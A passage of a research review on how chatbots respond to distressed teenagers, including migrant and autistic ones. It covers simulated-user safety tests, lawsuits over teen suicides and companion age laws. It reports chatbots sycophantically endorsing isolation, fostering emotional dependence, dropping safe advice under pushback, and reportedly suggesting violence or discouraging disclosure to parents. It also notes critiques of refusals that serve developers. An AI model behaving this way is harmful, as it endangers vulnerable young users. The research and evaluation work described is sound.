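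Teenagers can also reveal other people's private information. If a girl asks whether the police can deport her father for working on an expired visa, she reveals his legal status, perhaps from an account in her own name. In Herbert and colleagues' survey, 12% of the Australian children who had used AI had told it something they had told nobody else. About 6% had given the full names of friends or family, and 5% their address. The researchers did not ask about immigration status, so the survey shows only that such disclosures are plausible.

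The Ukrainian teenagers were both cautious and trusting. Many warned against giving AI personal information, and one girl was frightened when ChatGPT seemed to know something about her. Another had told it about herself so that it would speak to her better, but felt uncomfortable when it later used the information. Yet some assumed that the law and the companies already protected them, and they did not know where to report harm other than through a help button or to the chatbot itself. Ukrainians in the European Union have had a collective right to stay, so they have less reason to fear deportation than an undocumented teenager in Texas. It is unknown whether that teenager would be more careful or would just have more to lose.

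### Referrals that a family cannot use

Chatbots often answer a suicidal message with a hotline number and advice to tell a trusted adult. A recently migrated teenager may not be able to follow either suggestion. The hotline may have nobody who speaks her language, and the adult she trusts most may be in another country. She may also believe that calling will bring social workers or immigration officers to her home.

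Evidence from older migrants makes this concern credible. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that international students tend to underuse university counseling even when they have mental health problems, partly because they know little about it and expect language and cultural barriers. It is reasonable to apply this to teenagers, although they usually also need a parent's cooperation to get counseling. *Unmet Need for Mental Health Services Among High School Students* reports that, among American students with persistent sadness or hopelessness, those from racial and ethnic minorities more often lack the counseling they need. That study covers the right age group but, again, uses ethnicity as a substitute for migration.

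Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Conversational AI and young people's mental health*, argue that refusals and crisis referrals may protect developers while failing to meet adolescents' immediate needs. They propose that chatbots help young people reach support that works, rather than act as untested therapists. Most of the child safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) also wanted chatbots to connect young people with human help. Several added that imperfect chatbot support would be better than none for a young person who cannot reach anyone.

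Both arguments concern young people in general, and they become stronger if the usual services are out of reach. But they don't justify withholding an emergency number from a girl in immediate danger, even if her family fears the authorities. A better reply would give the number, name a service with interpreters and explain who would learn about the call. The explanation requires accurate local knowledge, because a false promise of confidentiality could seriously harm her family and make her less willing to ask for help again.

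For a less urgent problem, explaining what help is available may be more useful than giving a phone number. A boy from a country without school counselors may not know that he can see one for free, or that he does not have to be "crazy" to go. Surgo Health found that young Americans who had not known that professional help was possible were more likely to turn to AI. If newcomers more often lack this knowledge, they could first learn about such help from a chatbot.

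### Language practice, translation and private questions

The benefits are easier to see than the risks, but the evidence for both is equally indirect. One of Nourian and colleagues' interviewees used AI to correct sentences before sending them to teammates. Checking messages this way could help a teenager join a group chat instead of only reading it.

Xu and colleagues cite research linking fluency and frequent use of the local language to less acculturative stress. Lower stress may also be partly the cause, since people who feel at home probably talk more. Relying on a chatbot to translate everything could leave a newcomer with less practice. People who plan to learn from a chatbot may not follow through, either. One student planned to have ChatGPT gradually teach her to communicate better, but gave up when her other projects in the app distracted her.

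Chatbot translation could also relieve teenagers who interpret for their families. In *See me and hear me*, a study of Hispanic adolescents in the United States, a boy called Ken described his role as a translator, which the researchers connect with acculturative stress and having to grow up early. If his parents could use a chatbot to read a letter from school, he would have one less adult task, though he might still need to check the translation of anything medical or legal. Translation is a common use of AI among young people generally. Of the Australian children who had used AI, 48% had used it to translate, but some were probably doing language homework.

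The most personal benefit is the chance to ask about a new culture without looking foolish. A woman in the Eindhoven workshops who had arrived from Iran four months earlier wanted to describe someone's behavior to a chatbot and ask whether she had made a mistake or the behavior was strange. Xu and colleagues found that students often explained possible discrimination as cultural misunderstanding because they wanted to fit in.

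A recently migrated teenager might ask a chatbot about classmates who imitate his accent. If he already suspects racism, a sycophantic chatbot may agree, and if he blames himself, it may help him sound more like them. The chatbot has only his account, so it can't tell which explanation is right. It could still explain what this kind of joke usually means, ask how often it happens and whether his classmates stop when he objects, and help him work out how to tell a teacher.

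## Tests of chatbots with simulated teenagers

Interviews and surveys depend on what people remember, or choose to share, about their conversations. Researchers can observe a chatbot's replies directly by using a simulated teenager, an invented young user whose messages they send to the chatbot. They first write a profile of the teenager, covering details such as age, family, symptoms and way of writing. Then either a person types the teenager's messages, or a language model generates them in response to the chatbot. Clinicians or another language model grade the chatbot's replies against a list of criteria.

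Testing chatbots with simulated teenagers puts no real teenager at risk, and researchers can repeat a conversation with a single detail changed. But simulated teenagers can't become more depressed, so these tests can show whether groups receive different replies but not whether the same reply affects them differently.

### Approval for withdrawing from people

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, an early test of 10 chatbots, Clark (2025) posed as three fictional teenagers: a 15-year-old girl with depression who had stopped going to school, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode, and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. Each teenager asked every chatbot to approve two harmful or unwise plans, such as dropping out of school or dating an older teacher. Clark pressed the chatbots for a clear answer, and they approved about a third of the requests.

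Clark reports that two companions, Replika and Nomi, approved 58% of the plans, compared with 25% for the eight chatbots acting as therapists, which included ChatGPT and Gemini. However, his table lists 8 approvals out of 12 for the companions, or 67%. The compan
s' rate is based on 12 answers from the 2025 versions of the two products.

Nine of the 10 chatbots supported the depressed girl's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month without talking to any human, the most support any plan received. Some offered to draft a letter defending the idea to her parents. Three also responded supportively to a veiled reference to suicide, apparently without recognizing it. None supported the manic boy's plan to try cocaine.

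In total, the chatbots approved the girl's plans 12 times out of 20, and each boy's plans 4 times out of 20. But the three teenagers asked about different things, and a month at home sounds less dangerous than cocaine, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots treat depressed teenagers worse. Clark would have needed to give all three teenagers the same plans to compare them.

A newer test found a similar weakness in Replika. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine characters in 25 risky scenarios, producing 1,674 pairs of messages. Two characters had depression, two an anxiety disorder, two post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and two an eating disorder. The ninth was a man from the misogynistic "incel" community. Another model, GPT-5, labeled each of Replika's replies as harmful or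 harmless.

About 15% of the replies were harmful. The rate was 26.6% for the people with eating disorders, 14.5% for those with PTSD, 11.6% for those with depression and 7.3% for those with anxiety. When those with depression talked about withdrawing from their friends, the rate rose to 46.9%, often because Replika encouraged them to rely on it instead. When they expressed active suicidal thoughts, none of its replies were harmful. Both tests suggest that chatbots recognize obvious danger more easily than gradual isolation.

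The low figure for anxiety may understate the harm, because GPT-5 graded one reply at a time and the researchers regarded reassurance as a safe response. All of the harmful replies came in general scenarios given to every simulated teenager, such as risky sexual role-play, and none came in the four scenarios about anxiety. But if repeated reassurance keeps anxiety going, as Zaboski and colleagues argue, the same comforting reply may be harmless the first time and harmful the tenth, and this grading would miss the difference.

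Juneja and Lomidze's results are also only indirect evidence about teenagers. The two sample profiles they published describe people aged 26 and 27, and the researchers set Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. When they repeated the test with two romantic characters on Character.AI, 35.7% of the replies were harmful, so the problem is not unique to Replika.

### Teenagers who push back or refuse help

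A chatbot may give a safe answer at first and abandon it when the teenager objects. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 106 situations written by clinicians who treat adolescents. A language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17, writing short, casual messages. At a chosen point, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. For example, if the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and refused in the other.

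The researchers expanded the 106 situations into 983 versions and ran them with 18 general-purpose chatbots, producing 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each. In half of the conversations, they gave the chatbot a "teen-aware" system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see. They used it to tell the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 years old and that it should put safety first, avoid encouraging emotional dependence and point the user to trusted people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded the replies on 22 criteria.

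The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without the prompt and 24.9% with it. A chatbot was counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any copy of a situation, so these rates overstate how likely a single conversation is to go wrong. The chatbots varied widely. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the criteria and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4%.

The prompt, which told the chatbots that the user was 14, worked best against emotional dependence, where failures fell from 54% to 15%. Most of that improvement came from replies that only partly met the criterion. The share that fully met it rose from about 4% to 18%. When a teenager hinted at suicide risk without mentioning suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time, with or without the prompt.

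The chatbots failed more often when the simulated teenagers pushed back. Without the prompt, pushback raised failure rates by about 12 percentage points on diagnosing mental health conditions and on helping with substance misuse. In one conversation, a simulated 16-year-old with nightmares about an abusive aunt asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was PTSD. It first replied that it couldn't diagnose anyone, but after repeated requests it said that PTSD, or something close to it, was likely.

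When the simulated teenager refused outside help, failures on the dependence criterion rose even more, by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it. The reasoning that some of the chatbots record before replying suggests why. When a chatbot noted a risk there but skipped or delayed a necessary step, the reason it gave was almost always that the teenager had already refused.

Mock and colleagues do not report results by diagnosis or background, but their comparisons suggest how two groups could receive different replies even when the chatbot knows nothing about them. Anxious teenagers may push back more often because they keep seeking reassurance, and newly arrived teenagers may refuse a helpline more often because their families fear the authorities. If so, both groups will see more of the chatbots' failures, but nobody has used SAFE-Teen to test this.

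The researchers also connected directly to the models and wrote their own teen-aware prompt, because many companies keep theirs secret. A teenager using a company's app might therefore get better or worse replies than the simulated teenagers did.

### Companion apps in a suicidal crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested Replika and Character.AI, which SAFE-Teen did not include. The researchers, from a Singapore government agency and the AI safety organization FAR.AI, compared Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bully) with four general-purpose chatbots: Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A language model played six people, two of them teenagers, first as having suicidal thoughts and then as planning suicide. Each chatbot or character had ten 20-turn conversations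 with each person in each situation, for a total of 960.

GPT-5.4 counted "red flags" in the chatbots' replies, such as shaming the user, discouraging contact with other people or supporting a plan. The companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation and the general-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0, but the general-purpose chatbots varied widely. Grok had 12.0, the same as the companion app Replika, while GPT-5.5 had 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 1.4. The choice of product therefore matters more than whether a company sells it as a companion.

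The results for the two teenagers, in red flags per conversation, were:

| | Companion apps, suicidal thoughts | Companion apps, planning | General-purpose chatbots, suicidal thoughts | General-purpose chatbots, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 13 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Boy, 17 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

Companion apps did worse with both teenagers, and worse still once the teenagers were planning suicide. A 68-year-old widow fared worse than either teenager, with 29.2 red flags per conversation from the companion apps at the planning stage.

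The chatbots also treated the two teenagers differently. At the first stage, general-purpose chatbots produced twice as many red flags for the girl as for the boy, while companion apps produced slightly more for the boy. Across all eight chatbots, the boy received about 1.6 shaming replies per conversation at that stage and the girl almost none. Both profiles include anxiety as a warning sign, but only the boy's includes a mental health diagnosis or a family history of one. The profiles also differ in age, sex and writing style. Because there was only one profile of each kind, it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered.

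Chatbots that recognized a crisis did not always respond safely. Grok recognized the danger in 85.0% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained at least five red flags. Companion apps often gave sympathetic replies without directing users to help. When users had suicidal thoughts, the apps referred them to crisis support in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. A test that checked only whether a chatbot noticed the crisis or sounded kind would have missed much of the harm.

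### Which groups the tests cover

Two other tests choose their users' characteristics more systematically, though neither focuses on teenagers. VERA-MH, developed by the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented users, including 10 with no suicide risk for comparison. The researchers randomly assigned the users' other characteristics, including age, money worries, social isolation and access to care. An isolated user is therefore no more likely than anyone else to be old or have money worries, which would make it easier to study the effect of isolation alone. But the published scores are broken down by chatbot and type of behavior, not by group of users.

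The clearest comparison between groups concerns autism. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, asked six language models to choose between two courses of action, such as joining coworkers for drinks or going home to rest. They asked each question with and without a statement that the user was autistic. They also compared the models' answers to users who claimed a stereotypical trait with their answers to users who claimed its opposite, to confirm that the questions could reveal stereotypes.

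Across 345,000 replies, mentioning autism made the models more likely to advise against social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. The researchers interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found such advice supportive and others infantilizing. Newer models have since replaced the six tested, and each test was a single either-or question rather than months of conversation with a companion. But only the mention of autism changed, so it must have caused the difference in advice.

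| | Anxiety and depression | Autism and ADHD | Migration and language | Scores by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Depression | Neither | Neither | By plan, with one teenager per condition |
| Mock and colleagues | Mental health distress, but no list of diagnoses | None listed | Multilingual tests left for later | No, by risk and chatbot |
| Liao and colleagues | Anxiety in both teenagers | None listed | Singapore's languages, but not migration | By profile, not by diagnosis or language |
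| Juneja and Lomidze | Both | Neither | Neither | Yes, by condition |
| Belli and colleagues | Suicide risk and isolation | None listed | None listed | No, by chatbot and behavior |
| Wohn and colleagues | Neither | Autism | Neither | Yes, with and without autism |

Mock and colleagues keep their full scenarios private because some involve suicide methods or abuse, so outsiders can't count how many of the simulated teenagers are depressed or anxious. None of the six tests compares teenagers with and without ADHD, or recent migrants with classmates born in the country. So a good average score on any of these tests is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for these groups.

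### One worry from three teenagers

Wohn and colleagues' method could be adapted to teenagers and to longer conversations. Every simulated teenager could begin by writing, "I ate lunch alone again. I'm going to stop trying with people here." The second message would add one detail that differs between versions. A comparison version would add an unimportant detail, such as a late bus.

In one version, a boy adds that nothing has been fun for a month and that he barely sleeps. These are signs of depression, so the chatbot should ask him directly whether he has thought about suicide. It should take his loneliness seriously without agreeing that he should give up on people, since his low mood may have led to that decision. It might then suggest one small step, such as sitting with the classmate he finds easiest to talk to, and help him choose an adult to tell.

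In another, a girl adds that she is autistic and that the noise in the cafeteria hurts. The chatbot should find out whether she wants company, quiet or both before giving advice. A lunchtime club in a quieter room might offer both. The chatbot would fail her if it assumed that autistic people prefer to be alone, or if it coached her to seem less autistic so that her classmates would accept her.

A third teenager adds that he moved to the country five months ago and can't follow the jokes at his table. He needs short, plain sentences or an offer to continue in his first language. In a good reply, the chatbot asks whether his classmates are mocking him or just talking too fast. It might also suggest getting to know one person before joining a table of eight, and explain what a school counselor does and who would find out if he saw one.

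All three replies need the same attention to safety. The autistic girl and the newly arrived boy could also be depressed, and a chatbot that suggests only a quiet room or language practice might miss this. Graders would therefore need shared criteria to show whether any group receives worse care, and criteria specific to each version to show whether the chatbot has identified the problem.

A chatbot's answers vary, so researchers would have to run each version many times with different wording. Suppose a chatbot asks about the teenager's safety in 45 of 50 comparison conversations but in only 35 of 50 with the autistic girl. Mentioning autism and noise would have reduced how often it asked from 90% to 70%. The researchers could then mention the noise without the autism to see which detail made the difference. They could also have the newly arrived boy write in fluent English, in a learner's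 English and in his first language, since a chatbot may react more to how he writes than to what he says about himself.

### Whether simulated teenagers resemble real ones

A model that plays an autistic girl may produce a stereotype, such as a girl who takes every phrase literally and talks only about trains. The test would then measure how the chatbot treats the stereotype. Belli and colleagues left race out of their profiles for this reason and did not tell the model the names of the users it played. As a result, researchers cannot use the profiles to check whether a chatbot treats racial groups differently.

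Profiles can also be too extreme. Juneja and Lomidze checked their simulated users by having them fill in standard questionnaires, and both of the anxious ones scored 20 out of 21. This confirms that the model was playing someone anxious, but many anxious teenagers have much milder symptoms. Having clinicians write the cases helps, as in SAFE-Teen, because they can draw on real patients. But clinicians mostly know teenagers who have reached a clinic, and may be less familiar with newly arrived teenagers who have never been to one. Using several different profiles for each group would reduce the influence of any single caricature.

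Users played by a model may also write differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated and real users contacting customer service. The simulated users were wordier and more uniformly polite, and they volunteered more specific information. If simulated teenagers are equally forthcoming, they make the chatbot's task too easy, because a real 14-year-old might write only "idk im just tired."

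Clinicians have given simulated users mixed reviews. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reported that clinicians found a small set of early simulated users highly realistic. In a larger check by Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Spring Health clinicians reviewed 90 conversations and typically rated the users' way of writing only "somewhat realistic". Some complained that the users repeated themselves. The researchers had also told the model playing the users how openly each one should talk about suicide, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. A test may therefore include fewer guarded users than its designers planned.

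SAFE-Teen did better on this point. Clinicians rated its simulated teenagers "very realistic" in 7 of 12 cases and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. But these were adults' judgments of whether a message sounded like a teenager, and no adolescents checked the messages. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, published in August 2026, no evaluation had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, so it is unclear how closely any simulation resembles them.

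The graders also need checking. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was good both among clinicians (0.77) and between a model and the clinicians' majority view (0.81). However, the models they tried as graders identified only 77% to 85% of the behavior that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. In SAFE-Teen, the grader matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of ratings, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied at all. For the 58 ratings of actual replies, agreement was lower, at 0.66.

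The evidence that the other two model graders are accurate is weaker. Juneja and Lomidze's grader agreed with the researchers' labels for 86.8% of replies. Since only about 15% of the replies were harmful, a grader that called every reply harmless might have scored almost as well. Liao and colleagues had six experts review the red-flag definitions, but that does not show that GPT-5.4 applied the definitions correctly.

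Grading errors need not distort a comparison between groups if they are equally common in each. But the comparison would be misleading if the grader misunderstood a newcomer's English or an autistic girl's bluntness more often than other teenagers' messages. Clinicians would therefore need to check a sample of conversations from each group, and recently migrated and autistic teenagers could point out problems the clinicians missed.

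Even a reply that satisfies every grader may not help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line that the chatbot had recommended, and some found the recommendation distressing. Only studies of real users can measure whether a chatbot's referrals connect people to help. But a company can run a simulated test before any teenager uses its chatbot, and if the chatbot supports a suicidal 13-year-old's plan, the company can correct it without waiting for those studies.

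## Lawsuits, clinical case reports and the age limits that followed

Lawsuits are one of the few public sources of real conversations between distressed teenagers and chatbots. Families suing Character.AI and OpenAI have published excerpts, along with accounts of their children's mental health before and after the children started using the products. Both give only the families' side. The best-known Character.AI cases are ending in settlements, so no jury will decide whether a chatbot caused the harm.

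### The Character.AI cases

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* that hers was the first American wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide. She alleges that chatbots posed as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. She says that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a person who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

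She did not mention a diagnosis in her testimony. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Sewell had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, which clinicians now class as autism. His mother told the newspaper that he had not had serious mental health problems before. After he began getting into trouble at school, a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. He was already using Character.AI by then, but the date of the diagnosis doesn't show whether his anxiety began before or after he started using it.

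In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" that such output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by the free speech organization FIRE. FIRE thought her analysis cursory. The judge did not decide whether Character.AI harmed Sewell, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether they would justify a lawsuit.

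A second case, from Texas, concerns J.F., a boy diagnosed with autism. In the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), his mother, A.F., describes him as a typical child with "high functioning autism" until he downloaded Character.AI in about April 2023, when he was 15. The complaint says that within months he had almost stopped talking, lost 20 pounds and begun having panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. His mother says he had never before had severe anxiety or depression, been violent or harmed himself. A psychologist and other therapists could not work out what was wrong. By September 2025, according to *Testimony of A.F* (2025), he had needed psychiatric hospitalization and was living in a residential treatment center.

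J.F.'s parents did not allow social media, limited his screen time and blocked apps rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+ in Apple's App Store until July 2024, so he could install it without asking them. They did not learn that he used it until November 2023, when his mother searched his phone.

She found that different characters had responded very differently to the same danger. When J.F. planned to show his parents he had hurt himself, one character told him they did not sound like people who would care. Another suggested that killing his parents might be an understandable response to their limits on his screen time. But one character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline.

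These messages are the strongest part of the family's evidence because they show a serious failure, whatever caused J.F.'s illness. Whether Character.AI caused his anxiety and depression is harder to assess. His parents had to reconstruct afterward whether his use or his symptoms came first. He had also struggled at school before he was homeschooled, and anxiety disorders are common among autistic teenagers. He might have become anxious that summer anyway, turned to the characters for comfort and then gotten much worse because of what they told him.

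A.F. testified that Character.AI pushed the Texas dispute into arbitration under terms that J.F. had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several of the families' cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Garcia's suit is among them, as are others in Colorado, New York and Texas, apparently including J.F.'s. The court documents did not disclose the settlement terms, and The Washington Times (2026) noted that judges still had to approve them. A settlement would not establish whether the families' claims were right.

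### The ChatGPT cases

Suits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that many teenagers first use for schoolwork. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help, but acknowledged that its systems sometimes did not "behave as intended in sensitive situations", according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

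In its reply to the court that November, OpenAI said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that the chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Both accounts could be accurate. One reply that persuaded a boy to keep silent would still be harmful despite a hundred referrals, and it would be more dangerous if he had a history of suicidal thoughts.

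Another family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that sues technology companies, describe Mathias Habib as a healthy 15-year-old with no mental health problems. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The group says police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If all this is right, a rule that protected only diagnosed teenagers would not have protected him. But depression in teenagers often goes unnoticed, so the lack of a diagnosis does not prove that he was well when the conversations began.

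The Habib suit was filed in October 2026, and its lawyers expect it to join a proceeding in San Francisco that coordinates many of the California cases against OpenAI. In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued the company separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not. They also argue that sycophancy and imitated emotion keep people using ChatGPT and make them dependent on it. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. These suits could force changes for all young users, but they are not designed to establish whether an autistic or depressed teenager faces a greater risk.

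### What a case can show

One well-documented case can prove that a sequence of events is possible. J.F.'s messages, if genuine, show that a companion could discourage a child from telling his parents about self-harm, and that an age rating could make careful parental controls ineffective. Either problem is worth fixing even without survey evidence.

Individual cases cannot show how often chatbots harm teenagers. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that more than a quarter of American teenagers use chatbots every day, and a few dozen lawsuits are very few by comparison. But most families who suffer serious harm probably never sue, and some may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The number of lawsuits is therefore only a loose lower limit on the number of teenagers harmed, and the chatbot may not have been the cause in some of them.

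The cases also don't show that autism raised the risk, even though both of the best-known Character.AI cases involve a boy with a reported autism diagnosis. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a companion heavily, 10,000 of them are autistic, and one in 1,000 in each group comes to serious harm. That makes 10 autistic teenagers and 90 others. If half of the harmed autistic teenagers' families sue but only one in nine of the other families does, there will be 5 lawsuits about autistic teenagers and 10 about the others. A third of the lawsuits would then involve autism, even though autistic users were at no greater risk.

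Families of diagnosed children might be more likely to sue. They often have medical records that document a change, and some have experience of fighting institutions. A.F., for example, fought her son's school over what she says was its failure to follow his education plan. Lawyers, however, may prefer cases in which the child had no diagnosis, because a company can blame an existing condition for the harm. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and therefore which way the sample is skewed.

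Publicity also affects which cases become known. A.F. told the Senate that Garcia had given her the courage to sue. In *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm (2026)*, the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents several of the families, invites others to request a free evaluation. Deaths and shocking messages attract reporters, while a girl who slowly stopped seeing her friends would have a weak lawsuit and get little news coverage. Recently migrated families may be missing from the best-known cases for other reasons. Parents who fear deportation or speak little English are unlikely to sue a technology company, so their absence doesn't show whether their children are safe.

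### Clinical case reports

In a clinical case report, a clinician describes the history, diagnosis and course of illness of a patient they treated. These reports are a useful check on lawsuits because the clinician has usually examined the patient and is not trying to win a case. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco published one in 2025 about a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and ADHD.

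She had also been taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone without sleep, and either can contribute to psychosis. The psychiatrists could show that the chatbot had gone along with her belief, but not that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. A report on a 15-year-old would have the same limitation and be even harder to interpret, because many mental illnesses first appear in adolescence. Case reports, like lawsuits, also overrepresent unusual cases, since clinicians have little reason to write about a teenager with ADHD who used a companion for a month and lost interest.

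Researchers need to follow teenagers who do not come to harm as well as those who do. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found no study that had followed young people forward in time to see how chatbots affect suicide risk, help-seeking or use of treatment.

### Character.AI's restriction and bankruptcy

Character.AI changed its product long before any trial. It first added pop-ups that pointed users to mental health resources. In November 2025, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still create one-time stories and videos (Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026).

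State attorneys general consider the restriction inadequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they told a court that it covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, that teenagers can get around it, and that it does not apply to the Stories feature. It is also voluntary, so a new owner could remove it. The states want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats, check ages with more than a self-reported birthdate, and remove characters that pose as therapists or doctors.

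They raised these points because Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing high costs and possible liability from lawsuits. The company planned to keep the platform running while it looked for a buyer. According to Egypt Independent, it aimed for a court-supervised sale by the end of the year and would close the platform if no sale went through.

A sale could also give a new owner what teenagers had confided about their mental health. The states want all users to have a chance to delete their data before any sale. They argue that poor age checks between 2022 and 2025 probably caused Character.AI to record many minors as adults, so protecting only the accounts registered to minors would not be enough. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 could have her conversations sold along with the adults' data. Deleting her name might not help, since chats can contain enough detail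 to identify the person who wrote them, according to the states.

### Laws on companions for minors

New York and California passed two of the first American laws written for AI companions. Neither law bans minors from using AI companions. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. It requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

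California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. These rules apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, so, like Character.AI's own restriction, they can miss the many teenagers who lie about their age.

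The reminders may do little good. Schleider and Morris argue that there is no clear evidence that people use chatbots harmfully because they mistake them for humans, or that reminders make conversations safer. Some of the teenagers on Reddit felt guilty about neglecting characters they knew were not real.

Some lawmakers want to go further, including US senators who proposed a ban on companions for minors in late 2025. In August 2026, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* described state and federal efforts as accelerating, largely ahead of the evidence on what makes a conversation safe. Attorneys general rely heavily on older laws against misleading customers and misusing their data. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and no other state had done so by the time of the bankruptcy.

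### The dispute over uniform age limits

A uniform age limit applies to every teenager regardless of diagnosis, which supporters see as its main advantage. A depressed boy whom no clinician has seen would get the same protection as one in treatment, and neither would have to tell a company about his health. A limit based on diagnosis would give teenagers a reason to hide a condition, and it would do nothing for someone like Mathias Habib. It could also bar an autistic girl from a product her classmates are allowed to use, because of a difference in risk that nobody has demonstrated.

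An age limit could also remove something useful from teenagers who have little else. Schleider and Morris cite research showing that more than half of young Americans with mental health needs receive no support, and list cost, waiting lists, stigma and a shortage of clinicians among the barriers. If Character.AI closes his account, a newly arrived boy who has nobody to talk to in his own language may lose his only conversation on most evenings, while a girl with a therapist and two close friends loses little. The loss could be hardest for those already attached to a character, including autistic users who chose it because it was predictable.

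California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a similar view of a stricter bill, which he vetoed in October 2025. He thought its restrictions were so broad that they could unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI.

Limits on purpose-built companions may also protect fewer teenagers than supporters hope, because teenagers can take the same conversation to ChatGPT. Switching might be an improvement, since some general-purpose chatbots handled simulated crises far better than companion apps did, but others did about as badly. If stricter age checks require an identity document, an 18-year-old refugee without one that the company accepts could lose access, and an undocumented family may be afraid to provide any.

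The case for an age limit is strongest for open-ended romantic and emotional role-play, where the documented failures are severe and there is little evidence of lasting benefit. The case is much weaker for a chatbot that helps a teenager rehearse a conversation or find a counselor. Character.AI's restriction could provide better evidence, because 17-year-olds lost open-ended chat in November 2025 while otherwise similar 18-year-olds kept it. Researchers could compare how the two groups fared and track where the younger users went instead.

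### Chatbots as a bridge to proven help

Schleider and Morris want chatbots to lead teenagers to support that works. If a teenager tells a chatbot that she feels hopeless, for example, it would offer a short, structured exercise that researchers have already tested. The exercise would take place outside the conversation, so its content would not depend on what the chatbot generated. These "single-session interventions" teach one idea or skill and have a clear stopping point.

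The evidence is better for these exercises than for companions. In a large randomized trial among adolescents with raised depression scores, two online exercises reduced symptoms three months later compared with a supportive alternative. In another trial, people who completed an exercise along with a crisis referral became less hopeless than those who received only the referral, and were more than twice as likely to use the resources it offered.

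In Schleider and Morris's account, however, researchers delivered these exercises online or through social media, not through a chatbot. A teenager who came for sympathy might ignore a link or see it as another refusal. Schleider and Morris also have an interest in the outcome, because they helped conduct some of the research they cite and Morris runs Koko, which OpenAI and Character.AI pay to support users' mental health. The trials are still worth considering, but independent researchers should test the proposal.

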